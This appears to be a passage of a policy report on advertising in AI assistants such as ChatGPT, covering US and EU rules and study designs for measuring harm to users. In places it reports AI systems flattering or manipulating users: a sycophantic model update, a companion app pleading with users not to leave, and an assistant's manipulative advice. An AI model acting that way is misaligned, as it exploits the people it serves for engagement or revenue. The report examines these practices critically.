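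The public will learn only what the FTC chooses to publish, and the law bars the FTC from releasing trade secrets. These studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

### What ChatGPT's European designation requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being. Smaller assistants and most companion apps have too few EU users for these duties to apply.

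The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT, because it is based on the search function's 159.1 million monthly users and the chatbot can also answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system". If the Commission disagrees, the strictest rules could apply to a question about flights but not to a long conversation about a divorce.

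The EU classified ChatGPT as a search engine rather than an online platform. The platform label would have brought legal protection designed for companies that host other people's content, as The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* explains. It would also have brought the DSA's ban on using sensitive personal data to target ads, which applies to platforms, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*. The EU's general data protection law still restricts OpenAI's use of health data, usually by requiring explicit consent.

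OpenAI will have to publish a searchable repository of its ads. Under the law, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, each ad must stay there for a year after it last appeared. The repository must show who advertised, when the ad ran, how many people it reached and how the advertiser targeted it. ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), which compares the repositories of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat, describes such repositories as a way to find fraudulent ads and study which groups see which ads.

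For ChatGPT, the value of the repository depends partly on whether it includes context hints, which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations suited to their ads. If a supplement company's hint were "people who are always tired", publishing it would show that the company wanted to reach users with a possible symptom of illness. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, thinks OpenAI may resist publishing the hints. The law requires companies to disclose how they target "groups of recipients", and OpenAI could argue that hints describe conversations rather than people. She wants the Commission to settle the point in guidelines.

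Even with the hints, the repository would reveal little about users' welfare. It must include the number of people an ad reached, but not what they bought or whether they regretted it. Its geographical breakdown is by country, so it could not show whether people in poorer neighbourhoods see more ads, as the American audit by Lurie and colleagues suggested. It also covers only ads, so a sponsor's hidden influence on an answer would not appear unless the company admitted that the answer was an ad.

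### Access to company data

Researchers who want to know how users fare could learn much more from the DSA's rules on data access. Approved researchers can ask a very large platform or search engine for internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they can request:

- individual users' engagement histories and the content they saw;
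- data on how ads were targeted and what advertisers paid per click;
- the results of A/B tests of new features.

This list covers much of the information that outsiders lack. The public knows about the A/B test behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update mainly from employees and OpenAI's account. Under the new rules, a researcher could request the results of such a test directly. The risks that companies must assess include effects on mental well-being and consumer protection, so a study of flattery or paid recommendations could qualify.

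The researcher applies through a national regulator, which in OpenAI's case would be Ireland's. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that the study needs the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, but the European Commission says that commercial concerns alone do not justify an automatic refusal. They may instead justify safeguards, such as letting researchers analyse the data only on a secure system.

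Nobody has yet used this route to study ChatGPT's ads, because the duty has not begun to apply. Experience elsewhere suggests that the route could be slow. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research under these rules. A more encouraging example, from Vermeulen and Lemoine, is AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that is using its access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

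A company can also object that the data does not exist, and no regulator can remove that limit. OpenAI certainly records clicks and return visits, but it may never have recorded whether users got the cheaper flight, saw a doctor in time or made up with their sister. Researchers would have to collect those outcomes themselves and link them to the company's records with users' consent.

OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit each year and publish a version of its risk assessment. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that companies choose their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a conflict of interest too, though an audit can still uncover more than a company would volunteer.

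The AI Act's transparency duties, by contrast, add almost nothing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The travel site could comply with a banner that reads "You are chatting with an AI" and still keep its commission secret.

### Health rules

American law restricts payments for medical recommendations more tightly than payments for flight recommendations. The federal anti-kickback statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept money for recommending a product or service that a federal health programme, such as Medicare, will pay for, even if the advice is right. Prosecutors used this law against Practice Fusion over its sponsored opioid alert.

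The statute could therefore apply to an assistant whose operator takes money from a drug company to recommend its drug. A labelled ad carries less legal risk, especially if the ad's price does not rise with the number of prescriptions. But the statute covers only what federal programmes pay for. If a company paid the operator to have the assistant recommend a $12 bottle of vitamin D, and users bought it with their own money, only general rules such as section 5 would apply.

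The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress has exempted some software for health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. None of the conditions for this exemption concerns who pays for the software. A tool could show a doctor every study behind a recommendation, qualify for the exemption and still earn its money from the manufacturer of the drug it recommends.

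Software for patients does not qualify for that exemption, but a general-purpose assistant can avoid FDA review by making no medical claims. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency's decisions matter most to companies that want to market therapy chatbots.

An Illinois law from August 2025 creates a similar imbalance. It bans companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals can use AI for administrative work, but can't let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A company that marketed a tested tool like Therabot as a therapist would clearly be at risk. OpenAI probably would not be, because it doesn't present ChatGPT as therapy, even if someone in Illinois used it to discuss their depression every night. The law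 may protect people from false claims but also push some of them towards a less suitable product.

Utah has the law that deals most directly with ads. Since May 2025, a mental health chatbot there may not promote a product in a conversation unless it clearly identifies the ad and discloses the sponsor. The company behind the chatbot also may not use what someone tells it to choose which ads to show them. This second rule would stop most advertising of the kind ChatGPT carries, which depends on matching ads to conversations. But the law covers only chatbots that their makers present as helping with mental health, or that a reasonable person would expect to help with it.

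### Proposed laws

The most far-reaching proposal is the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission announced on 11 November in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could then investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

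The proposal would close part of the gap that Constantin identified. It would ban any trader, not only online platforms, from using sensitive data, such as health information, to profile people for targeted ads. The ban would probably apply if the advertising system used ChatGPT's memory of a user's cholesterol to select an ad for oat cereal. If the user mentions cholesterol and the ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, it is less clear that this counts as profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat raises the same difficulty with a DSA rule that requires an option without profiling. She argues that ChatGPT's memory counts as profiling, but a single conversation can also reveal someone's job, health and mood.

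Rules on manipulative design would also reach more companies, because the DSA's ban covers only online platforms, while the new one would cover every trader with an online interface. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A regulator could therefore argue that a companion app's message begging a user not to leave unfairly influenced a consumer's decision, even if the user paid nothing.

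The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time, but that figure covers the whole consumer economy. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal's article on personalised ads omits a general ban on those that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which was part of the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

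The European Parliament and member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so they are unlikely to affect any assistant before 2028.

U.S. Senator Markey has proposed the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would keep ads away from minors who use chatbots. OpenAI says it already does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, so for ChatGPT the act would mainly turn a company policy into a legal duty. It could change more at companies without such a policy. Markey has also written to AI companies with questions about advertising, which puts the questions on the public record, but a single senator cannot force a company to answer them.

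### A duty of loyalty

The laws that apply to the travel site's commission all depend on what the site hid or what harm it did. A fiduciary duty would instead forbid the company from acting on the conflict of interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* compares a developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business. The trustee has broken the duty even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a decision made for their benefit.

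This would make some cases easier to prove. To establish disloyalty, it could be enough for a user to show that the developer chose a more flattering model because it increased return visits, without showing that the flattery had damaged their marriage. The paper accepts that companies may consider profit and use some measures of user behaviour. Measures that track real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are imperfect, and relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading but won't correct the problem because that would reduce engagement. Targets for retention or revenue create a conflict whenever they influence how the assistant treats its users.

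A company would have to remove such a conflict if it could. Otherwise it would have to keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train the model, letting independent reviewers examine the training and recording the reasons for each decision. If that failed, it would have to stop the activity. According to the paper, however, separation is harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser, whose commission is distinct from the advice, because an engagement measure may be part of what the model has learned to maximise.

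*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) applies the idea to individual answers. If payday lenders had funded an assistant, it would have to disclose this to anyone who asked about a small-business loan. If a conflict was serious enough, the assistant could refuse to answer and explain why. Labels have had little effect in experiments, so refusal would protect people better than disclosure, but it would leave them without advice.

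Erickson expects companies to object that the duty is impractical or too expensive, and replies that law firms and medical practices could say the same but still manage, and that AI companies have plenty of money. The comparison is weaker than it looks because law firms charge their clients, while most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The company would need another way to cover the cost of reviews and the lost ad revenue. Snyder doubts that subscriptions and business licences can sustain affordable access for everyone. If a duty of loyalty ended advertising altogether, some people might lose a service that helps them.

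A court or legislature could impose a narrower duty that forbids commissions that influence recommendations but allows a labelled ad below an independent answer. That would remove the most dangerous payments while leaving the kind of advertising that OpenAI says it sells. It would be harder to decide whether a developer may choose between two honest versions of a model based on which earns more ad revenue.

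Enforcement is a more serious problem. Legal scholars who criticised earlier plans to make online platforms fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce the duty for so many users, and feared that it would displace stronger regulation. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and proposing it as an addition to regulation. This narrows the problem, but a user who loses $15 on a poor recommendation still has little reason to sue, and can't see the system prompts, training records and release decisions that contain the evidence of disloyalty.

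A loyal assistant could also become bossy. Someone who asks for the best vape may not want a lecture. Erickson would let the assistant warn the user and then answer, and would have it refuse only illegal or highly unethical requests.

### What each rule reveals

The table covers what each rule would let an outsider learn about users' outcomes.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Data for comparing outcomes |
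|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Existing law | No regular data; court papers and settlements describe single cases |
| FTC endorsement guides | Revised in 2023 | None; labels make ads easier to count |
| FTC orders to seven companies | Issued in September 2025 | Potentially useful, but public only if the FTC publishes it |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Existing law; the Digital Fairness Act would replace it | None |
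| AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Article 5 since February 2025; Article 50 since August 2026 | None on payments or outcomes |
| DSA ad repository | Due for ChatGPT by January 2027 | Ads, advertisers, targeting and reach, but no purchases or harm |
| DSA risk assessments and audits | Due to begin for ChatGPT in January 2027 | Company and auditor summaries |
| DSA researcher access | Due for ChatGPT by January 2027 | The best prospect: A/B tests, engagement histories and ad data, for approved studies of EU users |
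| California SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027, without engagement or revenue |
| New York companion law | Since November 2025 | None |
| US anti-kickback statute | Existing law | None, except evidence from prosecutions |
| FDA device rules | Depend on the product's intended use | Some trial results for authorised products, none on funding |
| Illinois and Utah chatbot laws | Since 2025 | None |
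| Youth AI Privacy Act | Proposed | None from a ban on ads alone |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Little, since it consists mainly of bans and disclosures to consumers |
| Duty of loyalty | Academic proposal | Records of design decisions, if outsiders could inspect them |

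## How a difference in outcomes could be measured

Access to a company's data helps only if researchers can use it to make a fair comparison. They need to find out whether the same person would be better off using the same assistant if its income came from somewhere else. For example, the effect of ChatGPT's ads on what someone pays for a flight is the difference between the price they pay after using it with ads and the price they would have paid after using it without them. Nobody can observe both prices, so researchers can only compare groups of people who are alike in everything except the ads.

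Most study designs can detect only the effect of seeing an ad. They miss any effect of ad revenue on how the company builds the model, which would also reach subscribers who never see an ad.

### The trouble with comparing free and paying users

Suppose a survey finds that 12% of ChatGPT's free users regret a recent purchase, compared with 8% of Plus subscribers. Ads might explain the difference, but subscribers also tend to have more money, may ask about different things and can use stronger models. The two groups may also feel differently about ads before seeing any. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred an assistant funded by ads and paying users preferred subscriptions. Free users who turn ads off are also a poor comparison group, because they chose to do so and can send fewer messages.

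Adjusting for known differences between users can make an estimate less accurate. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which Pandora, an American music streaming service, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads from 2014 to 2016. The researchers then tried to reproduce the result using only listeners who had received the normal service.

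| Method | Estimated change in listening for each extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Adjusted for age, postcode and past use | −6.3% |
| Based on differences in advertiser demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% |

Non-experimental data overstated how much ads drive listeners away, partly because advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the available ads, so they hear fewer per hour. The same data also suggested that more ads reduced paid subscriptions, when the experiment showed that they increased them. A comparison of ChatGPT's users could be wrong in similar ways, and without an experiment nobody would know by how much.

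### A random group without ads

The best way for a company to measure the effect of its ads is to keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who do not see them. Facebook has had one since 2013. It uses each new user's ID to decide whether they will see ads in their newsfeed, and 0.5% of users do not. Users stay in the same group for as long as they use Facebook.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much ads reduce Facebook's value to users by comparing users who see ads with users who don't. In 2022, the study asked 53,083 people in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a random sum between $5 and $100. Some of those who said yes later received a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook without ads and $31.04 to give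 it up with ads, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of $3.18 or more, so ads could still have reduced Facebook's value to users by several per cent.

Four of the seven researchers on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The study measures how much people want to keep Facebook, which is different from how well it serves them. Collis notes in slides of the same title that a full account would include what people buy after clicking an ad.

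People may also misjudge the value of a product they use every day. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The users spent more time with friends and family and reported higher well-being, but knew less about the news. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less and used it less.

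A holdout needs to last a long time. At Pandora, the effect of ads on listening grew for more than a year and ended up three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. Each extra ad per hour led roughly three more listeners in 1,000 to stop using the service and one or two more to subscribe. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, in which the effect on subscriptions settled within six months but the effect on listening again took more than a year.

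*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which gathers the experience of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, cites a survey in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Short tests usually show correctly whether a change helps or hurts a metric in the long term. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. But the experts named changes to content quality and very aggressive efforts to raise revenue as exceptions. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery by an AI assistant could plausibly follow the same pattern, increasing use at first and reducing it later.

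A holdout cannot show whether advertising revenue has changed the model, because both groups use the same one. To test that, a company could randomly give each user either the version it would choose for revenue or the version it would choose for quality alone, and then track the users' outcomes.

### An experiment that outsiders can run

Researchers can control what volunteers see in their browsers without a company's help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

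Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a final survey. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Emotional state did not change measurably.

This is better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, but it is not conclusive. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found during the experiment. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the main study, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% had fully complied.

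The experiment compares having an assistant with having none, so it doesn't measure the effect of ads. A similar extension could hide the sponsored box below ChatGPT's answers for a random half of volunteers, which would give outsiders a small holdout group of their own. However, the extension would not work in the phone app, and the volunteers would know they were in a study.

### Comparing countries before and after ads arrived

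OpenAI introduced ads in different countries at different times, so researchers can also compare countries. Ads began in the United States on 9 February 2026 and in the United Kingdom on 11 August, so for six months only the American users could see them. Suppose that in that time the share of ChatGPT-assisted purchases that people returned rose from 10% to 12% in the United States and from 10% to 11% in the United Kingdom. Subtracting the British increase from the American one gives an estimate that ads raised the return rate by one percentage point.

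This calculation assumes that returns would have changed equally in both countries without ads. OpenAI chose the order of the launches, probably for commercial reasons, and its products and users kept changing. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that the share of consumer requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. If Americans turned to ChatGPT for shopping sooner than Britons did, their returns could rise faster even if ads had no effect.

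A related problem arises in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which examines the staggered release of ChatGPT's search function. Households eventually used ordinary search engines less after adopting ChatGPT, but they may have adopted it when they needed more information. Users could not choose when ads arrived in their country, so the advertising launches are a better natural experiment in this respect.

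The effect of ads on a whole country would still be hard to detect, because many users pay to avoid them and most conversations carry none. Researchers would also need data from before the ads launched, which they can get afterwards only if shops, health services or OpenAI kept records. Ads had reached 89 countries by 21 October, so few large markets without them remain for comparison.

### Asking different plans the same questions

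Auditors can send identical questions to accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. They can do this without the company's permission, and because the accounts don't belong to real users, differences in users' income or needs can't distort the result. Auditors would have to make sure that the accounts use the same model. One way would be to create free accounts and randomly turn ads off in half of them, asking few enough questions to stay within the lower message limit for accounts without ads.

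Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, offer a way to make simulated users more realistic. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X, controlled by AI agents with 14 fixed personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but could differ in one detail that X could see, such as age. They define the effect of such a detail as:

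Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here π is how the simulated person behaves, s₁ and s₀ are two values of the detail, and E[Y] is the average outcome. For ChatGPT, s₁ and s₀ could be ads on and ads off, and Y could be the price of the first product the assistant recommends. On X, the researchers found mostly no effects when they combined all the personas, but effects varied between personas. An audit of ChatGPT should therefore report results separately for, say, a wealthy traveller and someone in debt.

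If the answers were the same with ads on and off, that would support OpenAI's promise of answer independence, but the comparison would miss any effect of ad revenue on the model's training, because that effect would appear in both sets of answers. Like the 2026 sock-puppet audit, this design measures an assistant's behavior but not what happens to people who rely on it.

### Assigning people to different tools

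Researchers could test whether purpose-built tools serve people better by randomly assigning patients to a therapy chatbot or a general-purpose assistant, both ad-free and paid for by the researchers. A difference in symptoms would then come from the tools themselves. None of the therapy trials described earlier included a general-purpose assistant.

Adding ads to half of each group would test funding at the same time:

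| | No ads | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | Group A | Group B |
| Therapy chatbot | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C shows the effect of the tool, and comparing A with B shows the effect of the ads. The study could also show whether ads do more harm in one tool than in the other. An ethics committee might well refuse to let researchers show ads to people with depression, so a first trial could use a less sensitive problem, such as planning exercise.

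Participants would know which tool they had, and some in the therapy group would keep using ChatGPT. Researchers should still count them in the group they were assigned to, because those who switch may be the ones the therapy chatbot failed to help. Equal funding during a trial also cannot undo the effects of years of commercial pressure on a product's design.

### Which outcomes to measure

Measuring user welfare takes several outcomes, most of which do not appear in a company's usual statistics.

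| Outcome | How to measure it | Data needed from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | Receipts, compared with the price of an equivalent product that day | None if users share receipts |
| Returns and regret | Shops' records and a survey a month later | None |
| Accuracy of beliefs | A short test on the subject of the conversation | None |
| Care sought in time | Medical records, compared with the date of the first question about a symptom | Chat dates, unless users share them |
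| Symptoms | Standard questionnaires before and after | None |
| Dependence | Questionnaires and failed attempts to cut down | Usage records |
| Approval on reflection | A survey after users learn who paid for what they saw | A list of sponsored content |

To measure any of these outcomes, the company would also have to reveal who was in its holdout group or collect the results itself. OpenAI already receives some purchase data, because advertisers can install software that reports sales back to it, but this data covers only companies that advertise. If someone in the holdout group bought a cheaper product from a shop that doesn't advertise with OpenAI, the company would have no record of the purchase.

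Trust, the last outcome in the table, depends on what users know when they answer. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice before and after a debriefing about its manipulative tactics. Among those who had not used a tool designed to expose the tactics, the average accuracy rating fell from 4.91 to 3.93. Researchers who survey trust should therefore tell people how the assistant makes money.

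### How many people a study needs

Small effects matter when an assistant has a billion users, but detecting them takes large groups. If a bad outcome happens to a share p₀ of people without ads and p₁ with them, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power). The table shows the results when 10% of people have the bad outcome without ads.

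| Share with ads | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 15% | 680 |
| 12% | 3,800 |
| 11% | 14,700 |
| 10.2% | 356,000 |

The last row could describe a case in which only a fifth of users see a relevant ad, and the ad raises their risk from 10% to 11%.

Even 14,700 people per group is a lot for outside researchers to recruit. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to recruit 625, and a fifth of those dropped out. At those rates, outside researchers would have to screen about 465,000 people, and paying $22.25 to each person who finished would cost about $650,000. A study that only hid ads would probably put off fewer volunteers than one that took away their assistant.

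A platform can easily reach these numbers. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which a platform varied the number of ads in search results for more than five million users over 66 days. Even if only a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users could see ads, a holdout of 0.5% of them would contain about 500,000 people.

Surveys are harder, even for a platform, because few users answer them. The Facebook study sent invitations to 9.6 million users, of whom 1.2 million saw one and 53,083 gave usable answers. At that rate, a holdout of 500,000 would produce about 2,800 answers, too few to detect a rise from 10% to 11%. OpenAI would need a larger holdout, repeated invitations, or outcomes it could get from records with users' consent.

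### What companies have published

OpenAI has twice reported that its measures of trust held up after ads began. Its update of 26 March 2026 added that users rarely dismissed ads. The update also appears in *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian page for OpenAI's February announcement. On 31 August, OpenAI said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong".

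Neither statement gives a figure, a definition, a margin of error or a comparison group. The first came 45 days after the test began, when the effect of Pandora's ads would have been far from complete. A low dismissal rate may mean only that people ignore the ads. Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI search could drop with ads, survey shows* cites early reports from some advertisers that users clicked on about 0.91% of ChatGPT ads, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search.

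OpenAI's August post is more specific about advertisers. One online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and a technology partner said more than 80% of the visitors its ads brought from ChatGPT were new customers. The post does not report whether those customers paid a fair price or kept what they bought.

Outside researchers have mostly studied exposure to ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), for example, examines who sees them. No one, including OpenAI, appears to have published a comparison of outcomes for an assistant's users with and without ads.

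For outsiders to judge a claim that ads do no harm, a company would have to publish at least:

- how many users it kept free of ads, how it chose them and for how long;
- how many ads the other users saw, and whether both groups had the same model and message limits;
- the exact questions or formulas behind each measure, with each group's result and margin of error;
- how many people in each group left, upgraded or did not answer;
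- at least one outcome outside the app, such as regret a month after a purchase;
- whether advertising revenue played any part in choosing which version of the model to release.

Most of this would fit on a page, and the company could publish it without revealing anyone's conversations or what any advertiser paid.
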